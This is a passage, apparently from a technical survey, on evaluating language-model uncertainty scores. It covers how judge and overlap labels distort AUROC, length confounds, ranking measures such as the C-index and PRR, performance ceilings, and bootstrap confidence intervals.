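The rule can instead use an embedder to convert the answer and the reference to vectors, and accept the answer if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. This handles paraphrases better than word overlap. But a wrong answer such as "Lyon" may still lie close to "Paris", and the right threshold again depends on the data. Santilli and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 for one embedder and found that agreement with human labels was very sensitive to the choice.

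Labelling answers with the same embedder that computes kernel entropy is also unwise. If the embedder gives "Lyon" and "Paris" nearly the same embedding, a model that alternates between them gets a low kernel entropy, and "Lyon" is labelled correct when the reference answer is "Paris". The score and the label then agree because both depend on the same embedding error.

### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that labels an answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked theirs whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply.

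*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares a judge, GPT-4o mini, with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3. Three people graded each of 200 answers to questions from Natural Questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The answers were chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

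Judges that see only the reference can still give low scores to correct answers that it omits. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, sampled answers from EVOUNA, a collection of question-answering outputs with reference-based labels, and estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect are factually correct. On 26 such answers, judges with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, where 1 means correct. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave average scores between 0.65 and 0.78.

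Their proposed grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise grades it using evidence from Wikipedia. It searches for evidence using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. They compared FactForm with eight other graders on fresh EVOUNA answers. The errors in the table are average distances from the right score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

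| Grader | Error on correct answers | Error on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| BEM, a learned classifier | 0.153 | 0.395 |
| Judge with references only | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm rejected fewer correct answers than the plain judge but accepted more wrong ones. It also cost about four times as much per answer. The plain judge was more accurate when the references were complete, so FactForm's extra cost makes most sense for data sets with old or incomplete references.

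### Human ratings

Human labels are the usual standard for evaluating the other methods, but their meaning depends on the instructions annotators receive. Santilli and colleagues told annotators to decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference and to ignore their own knowledge. Feng and colleagues showed annotators only the question and the answer, and had them look up the facts.

The two approaches give different labels when the reference is wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found a TriviaQA question that asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of. The reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a corruption of "wild cat". A fact-checker would accept "wild cats", but someone who followed the reference strictly might not. Another question asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year.

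Even careful annotators disagree on some labels. In Ilia and Aziz's study, Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.88 for TriviaQA answers and 0.75 for answers to deliberately ambiguous questions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

### What random label errors do

Suppose a score has a true AUROC of $A$, and the correctness function makes mistakes unrelated to the score. Let $\alpha$ be the share of outputs labelled wrong that really are wrong, and $\beta$ the share of outputs labelled correct that really are correct. To compute AUROC, we compare an output labelled wrong with one labelled correct. Either label may be mistaken, so there are four possible cases.

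| Labelled wrong | Labelled correct | Probability | Chance that the output labelled wrong scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Really wrong | Really correct | $\alpha\beta$ | $A$ |
| Really wrong | Really wrong | $\alpha(1-\beta)$ | $1/2$ |
| Really correct | Really correct | $(1-\alpha)\beta$ | $1/2$ |
| Really correct | Really wrong | $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the measured AUROC:

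$$A_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(\alpha+\beta-1)\big(A-\tfrac12\big)$$

If half of the outputs are wrong and each label flips with probability $p$, then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal $1-p$, and the formula becomes

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-2p)A+p$$

A true AUROC of 0.80 therefore becomes 0.74 when 10% of the labels flip. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the same equation. For balanced data, Amit and colleagues give the expected change as the error rate times $|2A-1|$, which is also 0.06 here.

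The damage is larger when most outputs are correct. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and flip 10% of the labels. The group labelled wrong now contains 90 wrong outputs and 90 correct ones, so $\alpha$ is only 0.5. The group labelled correct contains 810 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, so $\beta$ is about 0.988. The measured AUROC is

$$0.5+0.488\times0.3\approx0.65$$

The next table shows what happens to a true AUROC of 0.80 in other cases.

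| Share of outputs that are wrong | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Label quality thus matters more as models improve. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5 32B answered about 96% of the answerable SQuAD questions correctly. When a model is that accurate, the labelling errors of even a judge that is right 95% of the time would hide much of a score's real performance.

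Ielanskyi and colleagues assume balanced classes in the derivation in their appendix, so their simple equation doesn't apply to unbalanced data. Santilli and colleagues give a general version in their appendix that agrees with the one above, but they write "TPR" and "TNR" for $\beta$ and $\alpha$. These abbreviations normally mean the share of truly correct outputs labelled correct and the share of truly wrong outputs labelled wrong. In the example with 100 wrong outputs, both of those shares are 0.9, and putting them into the formula would give 0.74 instead of 0.65.

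Labelling errors in only one direction can be just as harmful. Feng and colleagues collected 141 answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, 115 of them correct. Exact match labelled 48 of the correct answers (42%) as wrong and none of the wrong answers as correct. Only 26 of the 74 answers it labelled as wrong were actually wrong. If these errors were unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.61.

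Random errors pull every score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking of scores stays the same with enough data but may change with limited data. In the example with 100 wrong outputs, a true gap of 0.02 between two scores shrinks to about 0.01, and chance can easily reverse a gap that small.

### When the errors favour one score

Label errors can change the ranking even with unlimited data if they depend on something that also affects the score. Answer length is the best-documented case. Suppose a model gives twelve answers, and every reference is one word long:

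| | Two words long | Eight words long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 2 |

Length is unrelated to correctness here, so using the word count as an uncertainty score gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. But ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 marks all the long answers wrong. These labels raise the word count's AUROC to 0.88 and lower the AUROC of a score that is perfect by the true labels from 1 to 0.75, so the word count wrongly appears to be the better predictor of correctness.

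Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. Their experiment had the following parts:

- **Correctness functions:** seven, including ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1, two embedding-based measures, a judge based on Qwen2.5 72B, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent.
- **Data sets:** TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and SimpleQA.
- **Models:** Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B.
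- **Uncertainty scores:** eight, including sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states. The number of tokens and the number of characters served as additional baselines.

The models had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", which puts overlap measures at a disadvantage when the references are short. Changing only the labels, while keeping the same outputs and scores, changed both the AUROC values and the ranking of the scores. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes were affected most. The two length baselines were competitive when the labels were based on overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from the judge or AlignScore.

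Four people graded each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B as a test of which labels to trust. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. These three also produced more similar rankings of the uncertainty scores than the other functions did. Some thresholds gave nearly all answers the same label, which reduced agreement with the human labels to chance.

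This happens because both the scores and the labels depend on length. Sequence probability tends to make long answers look uncertain, and ROUGE-L tends to mark them wrong. These errors fall on the same answers, so the measured AUROC of sequence probability is too high. If a score gave lower uncertainty to long answers, the same labels would make its AUROC too low.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports AUROC for individual uncertainty scores, and the table shows its figures for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions. EigenScore and eRank are computed from the model's internal states.

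| Score | Labels from ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Labels from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among these four. The drop for perplexity is 31% of the original 0.852. The paper reports it as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. Overlap labels can also lower a score's AUROC. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 when the judge replaced ROUGE-L.

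Adding five example answers to the prompt reduced the differences between the two kinds of label for most scores. The examples tend to make the model's answers as short as the references and similar in format, so fewer correct answers are marked wrong because of wording alone. This precaution is easy to take, but it tests the model in a style that users may never see.

Length can still carry some real information, since a model may ramble on questions it can't answer correctly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used averaged judge labels and still found answer length among the three best scores in 31% of their question-answering experiments. Semantic entropy was among the three best in 12.5%, and its length-normalised version in 56%. Every comparison should therefore include a length baseline, and a score that needs more compute should have to beat it under labels that don't depend on length.

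Label errors can also distort the choice of how to calibrate a model's stated confidence. Feng and colleagues used the Brier score, for which lower is better, to compare raw stated confidence with calibration rules chosen using exact-match labels. On the 141 answers from DeepSeek and Qwen, the chosen rules looked 0.239 better than raw confidence under exact match but were 0.103 worse under human labels. The only errors exact match made were marking correct answers wrong, and each such error favours whichever rule gives the answer less confidence. On a new set of questions, the chosen rules were only 0.017 worse under human labels, and the 95% interval included zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

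### Picking a favourable correctness function

If rankings depend on the labels, researchers can make a method look better by choosing labels that favour it. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each uncertainty score ranked among the top three in their question-answering experiments. They did this first with results averaged over several judges, then with the correctness function and settings that helped that score most.

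| Score | Top-three frequency with averaged judges | With the most favourable labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, nearly doubles its frequency. Three of the paper's four authors had introduced G-NLL, so they were showing how easily one could exaggerate the merits of their own method. The experiment is not evidence that anyone has done this on purpose, but a researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the one that "works" can produce the same effect unintentionally. Fixing the correctness function before computing any AUROC prevents this.

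### Averaging over judges

Judges don't always give the same verdict. Liu and colleagues show examples in which different judges disagree about an answer, and in which one judge changes its verdict between calls. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore propose computing AUROC separately with the labels from each of $K$ judges and then taking the average:

$$\bar A=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{AUROC}_k$$

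The judges can differ in model, prompt and sampling temperature. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimated AUROC reached 0.04, giving a 95% interval of about ±0.08. This is as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and adding more beyond about ten helped little. All the judge calls for the experiments cost around $40, because the judges only had to write a word or two per answer.

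The halving is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows from the sampling method. Each experiment had 14 judge results, some of which were repeatedly drawn at random with replacement. The standard deviation of an average of $K$ independent draws is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so averaging four draws must halve it. Averaging makes a comparison less dependent on the choice of judge, but it can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Feng and colleagues also object that if every judge rejects a correct answer because the reference list omits it, the average is wrong too.

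Averaging the judges' AUROCs also doesn't remove the bias towards 0.5. If three judges each flip 10% of the labels at random and 10% of the outputs are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.65 with each judge's labels, so the average is also about 0.65. Taking a majority vote on each output first would reduce the label error rate to 2.8% if the judges err independently, and the measured AUROC would be about 0.74. In practice, judges often find the same outputs difficult, so the gain would be smaller.

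Disagreement between judges can help find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement and found obvious labelling problems in most of them, including the damaged "(Wild) at". Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but removing every answer on which judges disagree would make the test artificially easy.

### Judges related to the model

Using the same language model to compute the uncertainty score and to judge the answers is particularly risky. Suppose a model wrongly treats Lyon as the capital of France. P(True), which is computed by asking the model whether its own answer is true, gives "Lyon" a low uncertainty. If the same model then judges the answer without a reference, it will probably mark "Lyon" correct. The measured AUROC rises because the same error affects both the uncertainty score and the correctness label.

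A reference answer makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Santilli and colleagues warn that errors shared by a judge and a score could inflate results, although they expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors. Liu and colleagues add that judges may favour their own answers or those of similar models. When the score is the model's stated confidence, an assured style might raise both that confidence and the judge's assessment of the answer.

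A judge from a different model family is therefore safer, preferably given the reference and some retrieved evidence. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the judge will still share some misconceptions with the model it grades.

### Checking the labels by hand

A judge that generally agrees with human labels may still be unsuitable for comparing uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz labelled answers from four models to 300 questions and ranked seven scores by AUROC, using either human or automated labels. A judge's accuracy only roughly predicted how far its ranking differed from the human one, and the best scores usually dropped the most. For Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous questions, P(True) ranked first with human labels, but its average rank was 1.4 with good judges, 3.3 with mediocre ones and 6.4 with bad ones. Each of these rankings used only 100 questions,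 so some of the change is due to chance.

A hand-graded sample can show both how many errors the labels contain and whether they favour a particular score. Grading some outputs from the group labelled wrong and some from the group labelled correct gives estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the errors are unrelated to the score, one can then reverse the shrinkage:

$$A=\tfrac12+\frac{A_{\text{measured}}-\tfrac12}{\alpha+\beta-1}$$

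That condition can be checked by taking the answers that people consider correct and comparing the uncertainty scores of those the judge accepted with those it rejected. If the rejected ones have clearly higher scores, the labels make that uncertainty score look better than it is, and the correction would make matters worse. The same comparison works for the wrong answers. The check is best repeated for every score under test, because the same labels can make one score look better than it is and another look worse.

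Feng and colleagues graded all 167 of their 998 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three judges, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest. They gave each of the random answers more weight so that the sample still represented all 998. This method concentrates human effort on the doubtful labels while still catching some of the errors on which FactForm and the judges all agree.

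## Measuring how well a score tracks the loss

Evaluating an uncertainty score requires a single number that measures how closely the score rises with the loss across outputs. For a binary loss, this number is usually AUROC. For a continuous loss, three measures are common, and they can give conflicting results on the same data.

### Continuous losses

Pearson correlation, which measures a linear relation, uses the values themselves. Spearman correlation first replaces each score and each loss with its rank from smallest to largest, then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The concordance index, or C-index, looks at every pair of outputs with different losses and counts how often the output with the higher loss also has the higher score:

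$$C=\Pr(u_i>u_j\mid \ell_i>\ell_j)+\tfrac12\Pr(u_i=u_j\mid \ell_i>\ell_j)$$

With a binary loss, the C-index is the same as AUROC. A random score therefore has a C-index of about 0.5, while its Pearson and Spearman correlations with the loss are about 0.

The five invented outputs used earlier to illustrate AUROC had scores of −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.3. The table shows how the three measures change if output E has a far larger loss, or if we leave it out.

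| Losses of A, B, C, D, E | Pearson | Spearman | C-index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 8 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 (without E) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

One extreme loss raises the Pearson correlation to 0.88, although score and loss are only weakly related among the other four outputs. The two rank-based measures don't change, because E already had the highest loss. But they also don't reflect the size of a ranking mistake. Ranking two outputs with losses of 0.20 and 0.21 in the wrong order lowers the C-index as much as misranking two with losses of 0.1 and 8.

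Pearson correlation also falls when the relation is curved. If scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 go with losses of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, both rank-based measures are 1 because the scores and losses are in the same order, but the Pearson correlation is only 0.76. Taking the logarithm of the losses would raise it to 1.

Pearson is the right choice for predicting the size of the loss with a straight line. Spearman or the C-index is better for deciding which outputs to check first. Reporting Pearson with one of the other two, along with a plot of the points, is useful because a large gap between the two measures usually means there is an outlier or a curved relationship.

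The C-index suits ordered grades, since the distance between a 1 and a 2 may not equal the distance between a 2 and a 3. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) used the C-index to test 14 uncertainty scores for language models that grade students' answers. They also computed AUROC, counting any wrong grade as an error. The same five scores ranked highest under both measures, in the same order.

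Turning a continuous loss into a binary one can matter much more. In the example, with the same scores and losses, calling a loss above 0.5 an error gives an AUROC of 0.83. A cutoff of 0.25 gives 0.67, and cutoffs of 0.15 and 0.7 both give 1. A cutoff makes sense if it corresponds to a real decision, such as whether a recording is good enough to publish. Otherwise it discards information and gives the researcher one more setting to choose. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) made a sensible compromise in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They graded long answers from 0 to 1, counted grades below 0.5 as errors for AUROC, tested other cutoffs, and kept the continuous grade for measures that accept one.

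### Rejecting the most uncertain outputs

A risk–coverage curve shows the average loss of the outputs a system keeps (the risk) against the share it keeps (the coverage). Suppose the loss is binary and the system rejects the five outputs one at a time, starting with the highest score. If the scores ordered the outputs perfectly, the system would reject the two wrong outputs first. A random order would leave the error rate at 0.40 on average.

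| Outputs kept | Error rate, rejecting by score | Error rate, perfect order | Error rate, random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.130 | 0.40 |

The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) is the share of the possible improvement over random rejection that the score achieves:

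$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\text{random}-\text{score}}{\text{random}-\text{perfect}}=\frac{0.40-0.197}{0.40-0.130}\approx0.75$$

Each term is the area under a curve, approximated here by the average of its five points. Papers often plot quality instead of loss, which reverses the sign of both differences and leaves the ratio unchanged. A PRR of 1 means perfect rejection, 0 means no better than random, and a negative value means worse than random.

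PRR also works for continuous losses. With the original losses of 0.1 to 0.8, PRR is 0.78. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) uses PRR for programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning, and measures an output's quality by its similarity to the correct graph.

The unscaled area is harder to compare between models because it also depends on the model's accuracy. In the example, the average accuracy over the curve is 0.80 for the score, but random rejection already gets 0.60 and would get more with a more accurate model. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) therefore prefers PRR, which it describes as largely independent of a model's overall accuracy.

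PRR values from different papers may still not be comparable, because some papers use only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50% rejection, on the grounds that rejecting more would be impractical in most applications. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% for one data set and 30% for another, to match how often errors occur in each. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve. In the five-output example, PRR is 1 if we stop after rejecting one output, 0.39 if we stop after two, and 0.75 over the whole curve.

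For right-or-wrong labels, PRR and AUROC rank scores almost identically. Amit and colleagues collect Spearman correlations between the two from earlier work: 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.96 on the science questions of SciQ and 0.98 on TriviaQA. Another comparison found an average of 0.96 over four sets of questions. Amit and colleagues also found a nearly perfect correlation on their own tasks when they pooled all outputs. Reporting both measures for such labels therefore adds little evidence.

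### Ceilings

Even the best possible score can fall far short of 1 when chance partly determines which outputs are wrong. Suppose a model answers half of its questions wrongly 10% of the time and the other half wrongly 50% of the time. A question-level score can do no better than give every question in the second half a higher value. A random wrong answer then comes from the hard half with probability 5/6, and a random correct answer comes from the easy half with probability 9/14. The remaining pairs are nearly all ties, so

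$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac9{14}+\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac5{14}+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac9{14}\Big)\approx0.74$$

The highest possible Pearson correlation with the binary loss depends on how much the error rate $p$ varies between questions:

$$r_{\max}=\frac{\mathrm{sd}(p)}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}}=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.3\cdot0.7}}\approx0.44$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average error rate. If error rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceilings would rise to 0.83 for AUROC and 0.58 for Pearson. If every question had the same error rate, the ceilings would be 0.5 and 0, and no question-level score would be useful. An AUROC of 0.72 is therefore close to the ceiling on some data sets and well below it on others. Only an answer-level score, such as P(True), can exceed these ceilings.

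The same limit applies in weather forecasting. Forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and hope that the spread of this ensemble predicts the error of its average. In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass report a result from Houtekamer (1993). Even for a perfect ensemble, in which the real weather behaves like one more simulation, the correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the absolute error of its average cannot exceed $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.

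This is because the spread describes a whole distribution of possible errors, while each forecast produces only one of them. A very uncertain forecast can turn out almost exactly right by luck. The *Spread skill correlation* entry in the American Meteorological Society's glossary similarly describes the spread as an estimate of the expected error, not of the error in an individual case.

The actual ceiling is usually well below 0.80. In the model that Grimit and Mass describe, the logarithm of the spread varies from day to day with standard deviation $\beta$. For a large ensemble, the highest possible correlation is then

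$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac{e^{\beta^2}-1}{e^{\beta^2}-2/\pi}}$$

They give 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical range of $\beta$ for real ensembles, which implies ceilings on the correlation of about 0.36 to 0.53. They write that published correlations generally stay below 0.6 or 0.7. Studies can get higher values by keeping only the cases with extreme spread, so a test set made up of very easy and very hard inputs may inflate the correlation.

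The ceiling also depends on the choice of loss. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, show that it falls from 0.80 to $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58, when one correlates the variance of the ensemble with the squared error. They also estimated the ceiling in practice by picking one simulation at random, treating it as the real weather, and recomputing the correlation. For rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin one to ten days ahead, the real correlations were 0.33 to 0.41, and the estimated ceilings were 0.49 to 0.68. Two forecasts with similar correlations, 0.33 and 0.36, reached 49% and 73% of their respective ceilings of 0.68 and 0.49, so the first had much more room for improvement. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) likewise recommends expressing the correlation relative to its theoretical limit.

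The same calculation works for a generative model with a continuous loss. For each input, one can set aside one sampled output as the reference, compute the score from the other samples, and measure the loss against that reference. This gives the correlation one would see if the model's distribution were correct. The correlation measured with real references can be higher, for instance when the model's samples vary more on the inputs where it is also systematically wrong.

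Averaging the losses of outputs with similar scores removes the ceiling on the correlation. Hopson and colleagues grouped forecasts with similar spread and averaged the errors in each group, which brought the correlation for the perfect ensemble close to 1. In the example with the two halves, the average losses of 0.1 and 0.5 line up perfectly with the score, but the correlation for individual answers is still 0.44. A high correlation between group averages is therefore good evidence that the score carries information about the expected loss, but little evidence of how well one can predict the loss of a single output.

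### Pooling easy and hard groups

A single number for a mixed test set can hide the fact that a score doesn't track the loss within any part of the set. For example, an image generator might draw the digit 1 well and the digit 8 badly. The table shows the scores and losses for three images of each digit.

| Digit | Scores | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 8 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |

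The Pearson correlation over all six images is 0.95. Within each digit it is −1, so anyone who used the score to choose the best of three 8s would get the worst one. The C-index is less misleading, at 0.6, because it counts correctly ordered pairs, regardless of the size of the gap between the digits. Subtracting each digit's average from its scores and losses before computing the Pearson correlation removes the effect of the digit and gives −1.

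*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for text. A model answers two questions ten times each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten have a certainty of 1. Only one answer to the second question is correct, and all ten have a certainty of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pairs of one wrong and one correct answer by whether both belong to the same question:

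$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same question. In the example of Zhou and colleagues, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same question, so $\lambda$ is 0.18. With 500 questions of each kind, $\lambda$ would be 0.00036, and the pooled AUROC would barely change even if the score ranked the answers to every question perfectly. With one answer per question, $\lambda$ is 0.

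Bulut shows how large this effect can be in real data. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the text of the attempt reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In a second analysis, Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal states after four tokens. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than chance. The method had mostly detected how hard the problem was.

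A score that measures only a question's difficulty is enough for deciding which questions to send to a person, but not for choosing among several answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of token certainty on five models, and all four were better at identifying questions the model could answer than at identifying the correct answers to a given question.

Some scores remain informative after controlling for question difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares only attempts at questions of equal difficulty. In these comparisons, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74, and a method that also uses records of the model's earlier attempts reached 0.79.

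Answers can also be grouped by something other than the question, such as their length. In the data that Agnimo and colleagues took from RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, longer answers contained unsupported statements more often. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained them, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. When they computed AUROC separately within each fifth, the answer's probability remained informative for Mistral 7B, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.75, but its AUROC fell to around chance or below for both Llama models.

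A good report gives the AUROC for each data set, the average, and a baseline that uses only the group, such as the name of the data set or the class of the digit. AUROC is undefined for a question whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Zhou and colleagues leave such questions out of the within-question average, so it covers only questions with both correct and wrong answers.

### How precise the result is

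An AUROC computed from a few hundred outputs is not precise to the two or three decimal places reported. The table shows the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 for independent outputs, calculated with a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil.

| Outputs | Wrong outputs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | ±0.06 |
| 200 | 20 | ±0.12 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | ±0.02 |
| 2,000 | 200 | ±0.04 |

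When a model is fairly accurate, the precision of the test depends more on the number of wrong outputs than on the total. A test with 2,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, is not much more precise than one with 200 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

The bootstrap gives an interval for any of the measures in this section without such a formula:

1. Draw inputs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set. Keep all the outputs of an input together.
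2. Recompute the measure from the stored scores and losses.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

If a question has several answers, resampling must keep them together. Treating ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent observations makes the interval too narrow. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) resamples questions with all their answers, which requires no new outputs from the model. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, not for randomness in the samples used to compute each score. It also doesn't show how well the score would work with another model or kind of task.

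Two scores can be compared more precisely by computing both on the same outputs and taking the difference in their performance within each resample, as Agnimo and colleagues do. Much of the noise affects both scores equally and cancels in the difference. With 200 outputs, half of them wrong, two AUROCs of 0.80 each have a standard error of about 0.031. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.020, compared with 0.044 if each score had its own test set of 200 outputs. Checking whether the two scores' confidence intervals overlap ignores this correlation and can miss a real difference.

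Small gaps often remain uncertain. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) uses sets of 100 to 250 questions and does not treat gaps near 0.05 as significant. Bulut tested whether signals from the start of an attempt improve on a baseline that uses only the problem. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on the held-out problems, but the 95% interval for the gain, −0.054 to 0.167, is too wide to establish a benefit or rule out a fairly large one.

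Settings should be chosen on one set of inputs and results reported on another. These settings include the constant $\gamma$ of a kernel, the sampling temperature, the embedder and the cutoff that turns a continuous loss into an error. Using the same inputs for both tends to inflate the results. If someone tries ten independent, useless scores on 200 outputs, half of them wrong, and reports the best, that score will have an AUROC of about 0.56 on average, although its true value is 0.5. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate inputs to choose the threshold above which it predicts an error, and Bulut fixed every rule in advance and used the test problems only once.

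Two initial checks catch most programming mistakes. A random score should get an AUROC near 0.5, and the loss itself, used as the score, should get exactly 1. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), the two values were 0.495 and 1.000. A second value of 0 would mean that the code had reversed the labels or the sign. If the code passes both checks but a real score gets an AUROC below 0.5, it helps to compare the score's average on wrong and correct outputs. If the average is lower on the wrong ones, the score is inversely related to the loss in that setting. None of these checks can detect label errors that correlate with the score; finding those requires grading a sample by hand.

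### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a threshold flags half of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. If 30% of all outputs are wrong, 68% of the flagged outputs are errors. If 3% are wrong, only 13% of the flagged outputs are errors, and a reviewer would look at six or seven correct outputs for every error found. Papers that report AUROC should therefore always report the error rate too.

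The area under the precision–recall curve, which some papers call average precision, depends on the error rate. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged. A score that is no better than chance has an area equal to the error rate, so 0.4 is poor if 40% of the outputs are wrong and very good if 2% are. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) also reports lift, which measures error detection relative to the error rate. A lift above 1 means the score detects errors better than chance.

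Two scores with the same AUROC can suit different uses. For example, two scores could both have an AUROC of 0.75 on 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Score X ranks 50 of the wrong outputs as the most uncertain and mixes the other 50 randomly with the correct ones. Score Y ranks half of the correct outputs as the least uncertain and mixes the other half randomly with the wrong ones.

| Task | Score X | Score Y |
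| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors found by checking the top 50 outputs | 50 | about 9 |
| Outputs to check to be sure of finding every error | 1,000 | 550 |

A team with little time for checking should choose X, and a team that must catch every error should choose Y. The risk–coverage curves for X and Y would show this difference because they cross.

One can also read such a curve at the error rate an application tolerates. *PredictaBoard* (2025) reports the share of inputs a system can answer when at most 5%, 10% or 20% of its answers may be wrong. In one of its examples, with a tolerance of 20%, one system must reject 80% of the inputs and another only 60%, so the second can answer twice as many. This share depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of the score, so it is a good way to choose a whole system but a poor way to choose a score.

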